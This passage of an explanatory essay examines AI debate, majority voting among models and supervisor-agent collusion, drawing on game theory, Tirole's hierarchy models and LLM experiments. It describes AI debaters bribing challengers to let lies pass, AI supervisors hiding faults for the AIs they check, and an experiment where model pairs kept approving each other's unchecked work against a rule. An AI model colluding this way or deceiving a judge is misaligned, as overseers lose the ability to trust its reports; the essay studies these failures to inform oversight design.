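Bob's method works on every question, and a truthful Alice with a suitable argument always wins, no matter what the other player does. Both guarantees therefore still hold when a third AI helps the opponent, as long as the third AI can't tell Alice in advance which claims Bob will pick. If it could, she would put her false claims elsewhere. The secret coin in Matching protected a player against two opponents for the same reason.

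Honesty is a dominant strategy for Bob given the rewards in the debate, but Alice can change his incentives by paying him to let her lie succeed. Suppose the loser of the debate pays the winner 1, and a successful lie is worth an extra 0.2 to Alice outside the debate. If Bob catches her, she loses 1 and he gains 1. If he deliberately picks a paper that she has described correctly, she gains 1.2 and he loses 1. Compared with being caught, she is better off by 2.2, while he is worse off by 2, so any payment from her to him between 2 and 2.2 benefits both.

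Raising the stakes doesn't prevent the deal. If the loser gives the winner 100 points, Alice can offer Bob between 200 and 200.2. The debate only moves points between them, so the deal leaves them 0.2 better off in total however large the stakes are. Zero-sum scores rule out side deals only if the debaters want nothing except those scores.

Here a third AI could help the patient as a second challenger who picks papers independently of Bob. Alice would have to give both challengers part of her reward to stay safe. The three can still share the extra 0.2 if they can make a binding deal, but her lie is at risk if either challenger refuses.

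For a simple majority claim like this one, the patient may not need a challenger. Bob only picks one of the 66 papers at random, so he doesn't have to know which ones Alice has misrepresented. The patient could pick the paper herself with a random number generator, and then Alice would have nobody to pay.

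## What happens when three language models debate?

Real language models may not behave like Sornwanee's debaters. Experiments can show what they do, but researchers use the word "debate" for two procedures, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes. In adversarial debate, a judge picks the winner. In deliberation, each model answers the question, reads the others' answers and may revise its own, and the majority decides.

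Most experiments with three models use deliberation, which gives the models no reason to form an alliance. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, describe adversarial debate and deliberation as two-player games. The adversarial game is zero-sum, but in the deliberation game both players gain by agreeing. Two models can still outvote a third, but they gain nothing by planning to. We can therefore learn from these experiments how models respond to a majority, but very little about whether two models would conspire to form one.

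Experiments with judges in 2024 used two debaters. For example, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters had trained against copies of themselves.

### Votes that fail together

Suppose a patient asks three AIs whether to have an operation and follows the majority. Each AI is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 34.3 percent, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1 percent, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. If the three AIs always give the same answer, the majority is right 70 percent of the time, which is no better than asking one.

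A majority vote among three AIs can also be less accurate than a single AI. Suppose all three are right on 55 of 100 questions, and on the other 45 two of them make the same mistake. If each AI is the one that is right on 15 of those 45, each is right on 70 questions in total, but the majority is right on only 55.

| How the errors fall | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
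|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 34.3% | 44.1% | 18.9% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| All together | 70% | 0 | 0 | 30% | 70% |
| Always in pairs | 55% | 0 | 45% | 0 | 55% |

Researchers often summarise this with the number of effectively independent voters. If ρ is the correlation between any two voters' being right, three voters are worth

3/(1 + 2ρ)

independent ones. The formula gives 3 when errors are independent and 1 when the voters are always right or wrong together. It can mislead, though. When the errors always fall in pairs, ρ is about 0.29 and the formula gives 1.9 voters, although the majority does worse than a single voter.

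If two of the AIs always vote together, the third never affects the result, even if it is always right.

Three real models can add little more information than one. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared stock predictions by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, which were right about 60 percent of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 64.9 percent of the time, but it was right 59.9 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Stock predictions may be an extreme case, because models that are all optimistic will be right or wrong together as the market moves.

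The gain from voting was also tiny in *SLMJury* (2026), which had small language models judge whether answers were correct. The five best judges could form ten juries of three, and the most accurate of these was right 89.61 percent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best judge alone.

### What discussion does to a majority

Discussion might help if models correct each other's mistakes. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten groups of three models. Some groups were copies of a single model, and others mixed GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared each group's majority vote before and after two rounds of discussion on 100 questions from each of three tests, and repeated everything five times.

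All ten groups did worse on common-sense questions after discussion. Seven did worse on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and four did worse on school mathematics problems. Many of the changes were small enough to be noise, but a group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40.0 to 28.0 percent on MMLU. A group with one of each model improved from 57.8 to 63.4 percent on the same test.

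Some of the drop in accuracy came from voting rather than discussion. GPT-4o-mini alone got 74.8 percent of the common-sense questions right. When it voted with two copies of Llama, a weaker model, they outvoted it often enough to lower the group's score to 66.2 percent before any discussion. After discussion, the score was 64.4 percent.

Discussion looks much better in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), which tested teams of three models on logic puzzles. Each character in a puzzle is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The teams had to work out who was who, discussing one character at a time. The share of puzzles they solved rose from 17 to 69 percent with four characters, and from 3 to 36 percent with eight. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of revisiting the puzzle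 one character at a time.

Wu and colleagues also tracked how individual models changed their minds. A model that began in a correct majority ended up right more than 97 percent of the time. When models began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4 percent of cases, GPT-5-mini in 30.0 percent, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as little as 3.6 percent. Such corrections were rare, but they improved the final result more than any other kind of change.

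This gives some reason to expect stronger models to resist a mistaken majority better, and most of the models in these studies are small or well behind today's best. But stronger models may also be better at building a majority for a false answer, which none of these experiments gave the models a reason to do.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) added a control group to isolate the effect of communication. The experiments used three copies of the same model at a time (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B). The copies either read each other's answers between rounds or, in the control group, reconsidered the question alone for the same number of rounds.

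After three rounds of discussion, the majority was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the initial vote for Qwen and Gemma. For Llama the gain was 0.5 points, which could be chance. Meanwhile, all three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often than the copies that had worked alone:

| Model | Gain in accuracy over the initial vote | Increase in unanimous wrong answers over working alone |
|---|---|---|
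| Qwen | 1.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Llama | 0.5 points | 7.4 points |
| Gemma | 1.2 points | 3.6 points |

Groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended up unanimous adopted the original majority's answer in 73 to 83 percent of cases. On questions where the copies had initially disagreed, three copies that talked for twelve rounds were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three that worked alone.

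A model's written explanation may not show why it changed its answer. Batra and colleagues took models that were about to change their answers and made them answer right after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. Qwen already gave its eventual new answer 65.4 percent of the time, compared with 22.3 percent when it was working alone. A claim that the speaker had a good record on similar questions swayed all three models more than a claim that the speaker was a professor. An AI that could lie about its record might therefore gain influence without improving its arguments.

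When models stop disagreeing, the patient loses a warning that an answer may be wrong. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven different models judge whether pieces of code were correct. After one round of discussion, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 percent, while accuracy barely changed, from 91.8 to 92.4 percent. At first, the majority was wrong in 24 cases, and at least one model dissented in 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong in 22 cases, and no model dissented in any of them. Every possible panel of three drawn from the seven models also converged rapidly.

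Persuasion seems to explain little of this. When the models reconsidered their verdicts without seeing the others', unanimity rose about four fifths as much as it did with full discussion. When Shu showed them random verdicts with stock explanations, 89.5 percent of the changes went towards the side the random majority favoured. The models changed their verdicts about as often in each condition, but what they saw influenced the direction of the change.

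The two studies disagree about how much models converge without talking. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, only about 36 percent of the groups that initially disagreed were unanimous after twelve rounds of working alone, compared with 94 to 99 percent of those that talked. Shu used different models and asked them to take a careful second look, which may explain the difference. Shu's results also exclude more than half of the cases, mostly contested ones, because at least one model gave an unreadable answer. Still, both results suggest that the patient should record each AI's first answer before it sees the others' and treat any disagreement as a reason to check further.

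### When a judge recovers a correct minority

If the majority can be wrong, a judge who reads the arguments might do better than a vote. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy such a judge could add. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six tests and discussed them for two rounds. They ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of them, about one in four. A perfect judge would have raised accuracy from 74.3 to 84.3 percent.

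GPT-4o, acting as judge, lowered accuracy. It correctly sided with the minority on 70 questions but wrongly overturned the majority on 94, a net loss of 24. It was better than chance at telling when the minority was right, siding with it in 40 percent of those cases and in 18 percent of the cases where the majority was right. But the majority was right almost three times as often. To break even with the same 70 gains, the judge could have overturned no more than 70 of the 511 correct majorities, or about 14 percent.

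A more cautious method did better. He and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on features of the discussion, such as how much support each side's reasoning received and whether the minority kept its position. It overturned 39 wrong majorities and 9 correct ones, a net gain of 1.7 percentage points. On mathematics problems, all 11 of its reversals were right. The overall gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same predictions to set the classifier's level of caution for each test and to score it. With one setting for all six tests, the best gain was 1.1 points. The classifier was also trained on discussions between models that weren't trying to fool it. A debater with access to the list of features could hold its position and bring in new arguments for a false answer.

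*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) compared voting with using a judge in groups of three, five and seven models. The judge, GPT-5-mini, scored each model's argument on eight criteria, including evidence and logic. It then averaged the scores of the models that supported each answer, so a well-argued minority could beat a larger group. This resembles counting evidence once per answer, which protects the truth in Sornwanee's three-debater game. The judge played no part if the models were unanimous after the first round, and a majority vote decided the answer if the judge's favourite changed between rounds.

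These are the percentages of MMLU questions that the groups answered correctly:

| Debaters | Three, vote | Three, judge | Five, vote | Five, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 60.4 | 67.2 | 60.0 | 68.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 72.6 | 72.8 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2 | 74.6 | 76.2 | 77.4 |
| One or more of each of these | 73.0 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.2 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.0 |

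Only Phi-4-mini, the weakest debater, improved much. The other differences are too small to be very meaningful with 100 questions and five repetitions. Phi-4-mini's gain nearly disappeared on questions about legal contracts, where three copies of it scored 64.4 percent with a vote and 64.8 percent with the judge.

Bilgin and colleagues don't report how often the judge rescued a correct minority, but their results suggest that a judge helps when it knows much more than the debaters. GPT-5-mini got 90.8 percent of the MMLU questions right on its own, so a patient with access to this judge would do better to ask it directly than to use the debate. When the judge and the debaters were copies of the same model, the judge added little, presumably because it made the same mistakes.

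An earlier result is more favourable to judges. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), Xiong and colleagues found in 2023 that a judge did better than a majority vote when discussion ended without consensus. A judge therefore seems most likely to side with a minority that is right if it doesn't share the majority's blind spots, can check the reasoning, and overturns the majority only on strong evidence. The first condition is hard to meet in oversight, where the judge usually knows less than the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that, with two debaters, human judges benefited from the arguments but weaker AI judges did not.

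### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to add a third debater that is trying to win while keeping everything else in the debate fixed. The closest tests change something else as well. *TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) puts several models on each side, but it assigns them to teams in advance, so none can switch sides or form an alliance with an opponent. Wu and colleagues enlarged a team from three to four models, but the added model was the strongest, and all four were trying to solve the same puzzle.

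A proper test would compare two debaters with three, using the same judge, questions, models and total length of arguments. If the length varied, the judge might do better or worse just because it had more to read. Each debater would choose its own answer and be rewarded only if the judge picked it. Adding a fourth debater would show whether the result depends on the number of debaters being odd or even, as Sornwanee's theorem predicts, but a fair test of the theorem would also need debaters that slightly prefer the judge to be wrong.

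The third debater could mislead the judge by joining a majority for a false answer because it expects that side to win, or by arranging such a majority with another debater. The experiment would need to distinguish these, and running the debate both with and without a private channel between debaters would help. Researchers could also have the judge count evidence once per answer in some debates and once per debater in others, to test whether counting it once per answer removes the majority's advantage.

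Debate between two models would have to work reasonably well before adding a third could reveal much about what the third one changes. When Chen and colleagues had two models argue over whether an AI's answer contained a mistake, the debaters often invented evidence or sounded more certain than they should have. For four of the six pairs tested, the judge's score for finding mistakes was 14 to 45 points below that of the better debater working alone.

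## Does oversight hold if the AI supervisor can make a deal with the AI it supervises?

A patient who cannot judge a debate could ask one AI to check another's work. Suppose an adviser AI reviews the medical evidence for her. Careful work costs the adviser 8 points, perhaps in computing time it would rather use for something else, and leads to a good result 90 percent of the time. Careless work costs it nothing and leads to a good result 10 percent of the time. She sees the result but not the work, so she offers a bonus b for a good result. The adviser will work carefully if

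0.9b − 8 ≥ 0.1b,

which means b must be at least 10. (The numbers adapt an example in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024).) She then pays 9 on average for work that costs 8. If she could see the work, she could simply pay 8 for careful work. She loses the other 1 because the adviser's effort is hidden and she can't fine it for a bad result.

A supervisor AI that sees the work could prevent that loss, but the adviser may then have a reason to pay the supervisor to keep quiet.

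### The inspector and the worker

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) analyses this arrangement of principal, supervisor and agent. In one example, a factory worker makes pieces, and an engineer counts the faulty ones in a sample. The owner sees only that the pieces have arrived. The engineer can leave faults out of the report but can't invent any.

If side deals are impossible, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the owner can cut the worker's pay for each fault the engineer reports, exactly as if she had counted the faults herself.

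Now suppose the worker can secretly pay the engineer. If each reported fault costs the worker 1 and the engineer finds five, the worker can pay the engineer 2 to report none, and both gain. The owner can't fix this by paying the engineer for each reported fault, because the worker and the engineer now care about their combined pay. If their combined pay falls with each reported fault, they will report none. If it rises, they gain when the worker makes more faulty pieces. If it stays the same, quality doesn't affect the amount they can share. In all three cases, careful work doesn't raise their combined pay, so the worker doesn't bother, and the owner does better without an engineer.

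The result is this extreme because the owner sees only the delivery and because side payments cost nothing to make. If she could also see an outcome related to quality, she could reward the engineer for it and give him a reason to make the worker try harder.

### The price of an honest report

Side payments usually lose some of their value when transferred, because the parties have to conceal them. Tirole published an article on the three-level model in 1986 and a version with such losses in 1992. *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (Baliga, 1999) restates the 1992 version.

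Suppose a task costs the adviser either 10 or 20, and only the adviser knows which. The patient needs the task done, so without a supervisor she has to pay 20. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the cost is only 10, and she can then pay 10. Hiding the proof is therefore worth 10 to the adviser. If a side payment keeps 60 percent of its value, the most the supervisor can receive for hiding it is 6, so the patient must pay the supervisor at least 6 for reporting it. In general, she must pay

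s ≥ kD,

where D is what the agent gains if the supervisor hides the report, k is the share of a side payment that reaches the supervisor, and s is the reward for reporting. A contract that meets this condition is collusion-proof, meaning that no group gains from a side deal.

If the two costs are equally likely and the supervisor finds proof of a low cost 80 percent of the time, proof turns up in 40 percent of cases. These are the patient's payments, leaving out any basic wage for the supervisor:

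| Supervisor | Total payment when there is proof | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Always honest | 10 | 16 |
| Open to side payments that keep 60 percent of their value | 16 | 18.4 |
| Open to side payments that keep all their value | 20 | 20 |

An honest supervisor saves her 4 on average, and one who would accept side payments saves her 1.6. If no value is lost in making a side payment, the supervisor saves her nothing, as in the factory.

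The more the adviser stands to lose from an honest report, the more the patient must pay the supervisor to make one. If the patient cut the adviser's pay by only 5 when the supervisor found proof, she would need to pay the supervisor 3 instead of 6, but she would also save less. Tirole suggests that this is one reason organisations use weaker incentives than economic theory would otherwise recommend. The patient can also pay the supervisor less if side payments are harder to make, so she gains from anything that makes them more wasteful, even if she can't stop them.

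Human auditors are rarely paid according to what they report. *Monitoring and Collusion*, which compares "carrots" and "sticks" for auditors, points out that the theory predicts such fees, but that in practice auditors' incentives come mostly from the threat of lawsuits.

### Evidence that a supervisor can hide or forge

The patient has to pay the 6 regularly because low-cost tasks keep turning up. Careless work is different because the adviser can avoid it. *On monitoring and collusion in hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) shows that collusion adds nothing to the principal's costs if the supervisor monitors effort and can hide evidence but not forge it. Suppose careless work would cost the adviser a fee of 10 if the supervisor proved it. The patient promises the supervisor 10 for such proof, which the adviser can't outbid. The adviser therefore works carefully, so there is no proof and the patient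 never pays the 10.

In *Optimal Monitoring in Hierarchical Relationships* (Kessler, 2000), collusion adds to the principal's costs only when the supervisor can falsify evidence. An AI supervisor could falsely report that the adviser's reasoning looks careless in order to collect the reward, but it could not fake a software test that fails whenever anyone runs it.

Baliga shows that forgery need not add anything to the price of 6 when the supervisor reports on the cost of a task. The adviser knows what the supervisor has found, so the patient can ask both and compare their answers:

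| What they report | Adviser gets for doing the task | Supervisor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both report evidence of a low cost | 10 | 6 |
| Both report no evidence | 20 | 0 |
| Their reports differ | 0 | 0 |

A supervisor that invents evidence gains 6 if the adviser confirms it and nothing otherwise. Confirming it would cost the adviser 10, more than the supervisor could repay. If both deny real evidence, the adviser gains 10, but at most 6 of that can reach the supervisor, which is no more than it gets for honesty. The patient, who is the principal here, might also bribe one of them to disagree to avoid paying either, so Baliga adds a large fine on the principal.

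However, the same payments allow another equilibrium in which both AIs always report no evidence. If only the supervisor told the truth, it would get nothing, because the reports would differ. The pair wouldn't agree to switch to honesty either, since the adviser would lose more than the supervisor gained. The scheme makes honesty stable, but it doesn't ensure that two AIs will start out honest.

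Side deals are also harder to make when the colluders have secrets from each other. In *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003), the supervisor has only a rough idea of the agent's costs, so it doesn't know how much the agent would gain from a false report. If it tries to take a large share of that gain, it has to accept a less profitable deal in some cases. This makes collusion cheaper to prevent, so the supervisor's reports are still useful to the principal even though they can be forged.

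This means a supervisor can know too much about the agent. If it knows the agent's costs exactly, the two can make a perfect deal and act as one party. A supervisor that knows nothing about those costs is no use either, so the best one has partial knowledge of them. Using copies of the same AI model as supervisor and agent may therefore be a poor choice, because each could predict the other's information and goals.

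### A supervisor with a stake in the result

Another remedy is to have the supervisor pay a fixed fee and receive the value of the result. If a good result is worth 30 to the patient, careful work raises the average value from 3 to 27. The supervisor would gain 24 from careful work that costs the adviser 8, so it would want the adviser to work carefully. Tirole points out that side deals then do no harm, because the principal's income is fixed and the supervisor has taken over her role.

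This works only if the supervisor is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average payoff, because it would have to pay its fee even when the result was bad. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that using a risk-neutral supervisor works as well as seeing its information directly, while a risk-averse one needs some insurance, which weakens its incentives. The risk-averse AIs that Forethought proposes might accept less in a bargain, but they would be less suited to supervising.

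It also requires someone to measure the true result eventually. A patient can find out whether a treatment worked, but people may not find out whether an AI's safety research was sound until years later, when it is too late to adjust the supervisor's training.

Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, add that the principal can benefit if the supervisor is able to make deals before the agent finishes working. Their supervisor can forge reports, so it can sell a good report to a careless agent or threaten an honest one with a bad report. If the supervisor arrives after the agent has finished, it chooses whichever report is most profitable, and its information is useless. If it arrives earlier and can commit to a promise, and the principal rewards both supervisor and agent for success, it does best by promising to report fairly, because an agent that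 expects threats has less reason to work.

But a supervisor that is present during the work may share the blame for mistakes. Tirole gives the example of a colonel who covers up for a regiment because reporting its failure would mean admitting poor supervision. He expects this problem to disappear if the supervisor decides how closely to look only after the agent has acted.

### When tolerating a cover-up is cheaper

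Preventing side deals can also punish honest agents for a supervisor's mistakes. *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2021) studies one supervisor who watches two agents. The supervisor either sees correctly whether each agent worked or gets a random observation. The result is always good if both agents work, and the principal pays nobody if the result is bad.

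To prevent every side deal, the principal withholds the wage of any agent reported for shirking and gives it to the supervisor. An agent who worked loses their wage if the supervisor mistakenly reports them, so wages must be high enough to make up for this risk.

Under the alternative contract, the supervisor gets nothing from the principal. If it sees only one agent shirking, that agent shares its wage with the supervisor in return for a good report. The agent therefore keeps part of its wage whether it shirked or the supervisor was mistaken. If the supervisor reports that neither agent worked, the principal assumes the report is wrong and pays both, because each agent has a reason to work as long as the other does.

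Suppose work costs each agent 1, a good result is 50 percent likely if one of them shirks, and an accused agent splits its wage equally with the supervisor. If the agents are risk-neutral, the formulas in Che and colleagues give these total payments:

| Chance that the supervisor sees correctly | Ignore the supervisor | Prevent all side deals | Tolerate the cover-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 4.00 | 3.90 | 3.66 |
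| 60% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 3.20 |

Tolerating some collusion is the principal's best option when the supervisor is moderately accurate. If the supervisor is very inaccurate, she should ignore it, and if it is accurate enough, she should prevent side deals.

The contract accounts for deals between the supervisor and the agents after the work is done, but not for a deal between the two agents to shirk together. If a good result were 45 percent likely even when neither worked, each agent in the first row would average 0.76 if they both shirked and 0.68 if they both worked. Even if the supervisor honestly reported that neither had worked, the principal would dismiss the report as a mistake.

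### A second worker instead of a supervisor

The third AI could instead share the work, with both AIs earning a bonus for a good joint result. In 1982, the economist Bengt Holmström analysed how each member of such a team is tempted to rely on the others' effort.

*Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) gives an example that shows how expensive this can be. With the numbers scaled up, success is worth 100 to the principal and effort costs each AI 25. The chance of success is 50 percent if one AI works and 75 percent if both do. A single AI will work for a bonus of 50, paid on success, which leaves the principal with 25 on average. With two AIs, the second one's effort adds only 25 percentage points to the chance of success, so each needs a bonus of 100 to work when the other does. The principal would then owe 200 for a success worth 100, so she should hire only one.

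A side deal between the workers would make the team cheaper. If they could make a binding agreement about how hard to work, they would compare their combined bonus with their combined costs, and a total bonus of 100 instead of 200 would be just enough to get both to work. In this example, the principal would still do better to hire one AI, which would leave it with 25 instead of nothing. The workers would gain by agreeing not to rely on each other's effort, unlike Tirole's supervisor and agent, who gain by agreeing to hide something.

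A team can also have good and bad equilibria under the same contract. Suppose the chance of success in the example is instead 25 percent if one AI works and 100 percent if both do. A bonus of 34 each is enough if each AI expects the other to work, because working then adds 0.75 × 34 = 25.5 to its average pay. But if each expects the other to shirk, working adds only 0.25 × 34 = 8.5, so neither works. To make work worthwhile whatever the other does, the principal would have to offer 100 each.

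When each AI can choose among many actions, this gap may be impossible to close. Feldman describes cases in which the best equilibrium of the best contract is worth much more to the principal than the worst, and no contract guarantees more than the lower amount. But if additional work has diminishing returns, *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2024) gives a method for finding a contract under which the principal gets at least a fixed fraction of the best possible payoff in every equilibrium. One step of the proof slightly more than doubles the payments of a suitable contract, which ensures that every equilibrium produces at least half the success the original plan aimed for.

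The fraction may be small. A related proof, for AIs that choose only whether to work, guarantees 1/128. These guarantees are also for Nash equilibria, which need not be coalition-proof, so two AIs might still gain by changing their behaviour together.

### Contracts that AI agents learn

If the principal can see what each AI does, she can pay less to make good behaviour each AI's best choice. In the last example, she could promise 100 to an AI that works while the other shirks, but only 34 each if both work. Each AI then does best by working, whatever it expects the other to do, so both work and she never has to pay the 100.

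Ivanov and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards, to find payments of this kind in the Coin Game. In this game, a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gets 1 point for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other. Their combined score is highest when each takes only its own colour, but selfish agents take both colours.

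A third program, acting as principal, learned to recommend moves and pay agents for following them. In training, the agents earned as much in total as fully cooperative ones, and the payments came to just over 30 percent of that total. Ivanov and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch under the learned payments. The new agents followed the recommendations in about 80 to 90 percent of situations and did almost as well. A simpler scheme with the same budget, which paid out a constant share of the agents' total reward, did much worse.

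The researchers also checked whether an agent could gain by ignoring the recommendations. On average, it gained almost nothing, whether the other agent followed the recommendations or its own learned strategy. But they didn't test whether the two agents could gain by deviating together. Such a pair can exploit a promise that the principal expects never to pay. If she promised 200 instead of 100 to an AI that works while the other shirks, the two could take turns shirking. The one that worked would earn 0.25 × 200 − 25 = 25 on average, more than the combined 18 they would earn if both worked for 34 each.

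### What AIs could trade instead of money

Tirole used money in the model for convenience but thought most real side payments were favours, because money is easier to trace. For example, workers avoid causing trouble for a foreman who protects them, and defence contractors hire officials who have dealt with them. Even if the principal notices a favour, she may be unable to prove it, since the contractor can say that the official was the best candidate.

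Two AIs that check each other's work could exchange approval. This may be worse than a bribe, because approval can be valuable to the AI that receives it while the AI that gives it loses almost nothing. If the adviser loses 1 by doing a favour worth 2 to the supervisor, k is 2. The patient would then have to pay the supervisor up to 20 for a report that saves her 10, so she would do better without it.

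The supervisor and agent also need a way to enforce their deal. Tirole emphasises repeated dealings, in which each side keeps its promises so that the other will keep cooperating. The agent can often enforce the deal this way because it knows what the supervisor saw and can tell whether the supervisor kept quiet. The principal can't easily tell whether the supervisor was loyal to her. Tirole therefore expects organisations to keep relationships between supervisors and agents short, for example by moving staff around, hiring outside consultants or using anonymous referees.

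The equivalent for AIs would be to use a new supervisor for each check and not let it know whose work it is checking. That should help against deals that depend on future favours. It may help less if the supervisors are copies of one model with the same goals, since one copy might do a favour that benefits another.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that an AI has reason to scheme if it has different goals from the principal, has private information and knows about the oversight. An AI supervisor could meet all three conditions as easily as the AI it supervises.

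### Two models that check each other

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, October 2026) tested what ends collusion once it has started. Two copies of a language model each checked a piece of code and then accepted or rejected the other's work. A rule allowed them to accept only after reading the other's complete log, but the logs were too long to send, so following the rule meant rejecting everything. The reward, however, usually favoured accepting. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both copies accepted.

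He saved 15 histories for each of three models after the pair had colluded twice, then continued each history under different conditions. To replace a partner, he erased one model's memory. These are the percentages of later episodes in which both accepted:

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| The reward stopped, and the models knew | 56 | 100 | 97 |
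| Accepting without the log cost 10 points, with no explanation | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One new partner, no reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One new partner, reward continued | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| No memory for either model, no reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the reward was not enough to stop collusion, although pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude at all. When there was no reward, replacing one partner stopped mutual acceptance, but only because the newcomer refused to accept the remaining model's work. The remaining model still accepted most of the newcomer's work: 73 percent for GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent for DeepSeek and 56 percent for Gemini.

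These models did a favour and got nothing in return, which doesn't fit the kind of bargain Tirole describes. They seem to have learned that a summary was good enough. Giving a supervisor a larger reward than the agent can offer works against bribery, but it may not change a habit that no longer depends on a bribe.

Collusion often returned with the new partner if the reward continued. GPT-6-Luna pairs that included one experienced model colluded at least twice within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs when both models were new. Gemini pairs did so in 13 of 15 runs with one experienced model and 4 of 15 with two new ones. DeepSeek pairs did so in every run under both conditions. Choosing a newcomer from a different model family didn't reliably prevent this, and collusion returned in 69 of 90 such runs. Rotating supervisors, as Tirole suggests, may therefore fail if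 the incentive remains and one of the old parties stays.

Erasing both memories ended collusion, but erasing part of them usually didn't. Cahyono tried removing only the past messages, only the private reflections or only the reasons for each verdict. Collusion stopped completely only when GPT-6-Luna lost its past messages. It continued in the other eight combinations of model and missing part, although sometimes at a much lower rate.

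The most practical remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told the models that they could now send complete logs, then gave one of them faulty work. GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek accepted their partner's faulty work in none of 45 cases, and Gemini accepted it in 2 of 45. The test involved no penalty or loss of memory.

The experiment covers one kind of task and only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes, so it may overstate how persistent collusion usually is. The rule also made it impossible to approve even good work, which gave the models an excuse that a bribed supervisor wouldn't have. Once they could read the logs, they got no reward for accepting faulty work, so the repair doesn't show what they would do if hiding a fault benefited both of them.

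## Do reinforcement-learning agents form alliances against a third?

The language models that approved each other's work in Cahyono's experiment had already learned a great deal from human text. Agents that start out acting at random and learn only from rewards provide a cleaner test of whether self-interest alone leads two AIs to combine against a third. Researchers at DeepMind published two sets of experiments with such agents in 2020. The agents in one set missed alliances that would have earned them high rewards, while those in the other readily formed teams under rules that made every agreement binding.

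### When an alliance is a dilemma

Hughes and colleagues hold one player's strategy fixed and look at the game that remains between the other two. They call the situation an alliance dilemma if this remaining game is a social dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets S and the defector gets T. The game is a social dilemma if

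R > P, R > S, and either T > R or P > S.

The first two conditions make mutual cooperation better than mutual defection or being exploited. The last gives each player a reason to defect anyway, out of greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The dilemma is strict if 2R > T + S, which means the players do worse by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating.

Suppose adviser C always recommends the operation in the Matching game, where a lone dissenter gets none of the 12 credits. A and B could shut C out by both recommending the drug:

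| | B recommends the drug | B recommends the operation |
|---|---|---|
| A recommends the drug | 6, 6 | 0, 6 |
| A recommends the operation | 6, 0 | 4, 4 |

Here R is 6, P is 4, S is 0 and T is 6. Neither adviser gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, but an adviser who is the only one to recommend the drug gets nothing, so this is a strict dilemma that comes from fear.

If B recommends the drug with probability p, A earns an average of 6p credits by recommending the drug and 6p + 4(1 − p) by recommending the operation. The operation is better unless B is certain to cooperate, so A learns to side with C, and B learns to do the same. Hughes and colleagues used gradient-based learning, which gradually makes an agent more likely to do whatever has earned it more. From every starting point except a perfect alliance, A and B both ended up siding with C. They each got a third of the credits,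 when an alliance would have given them half each.

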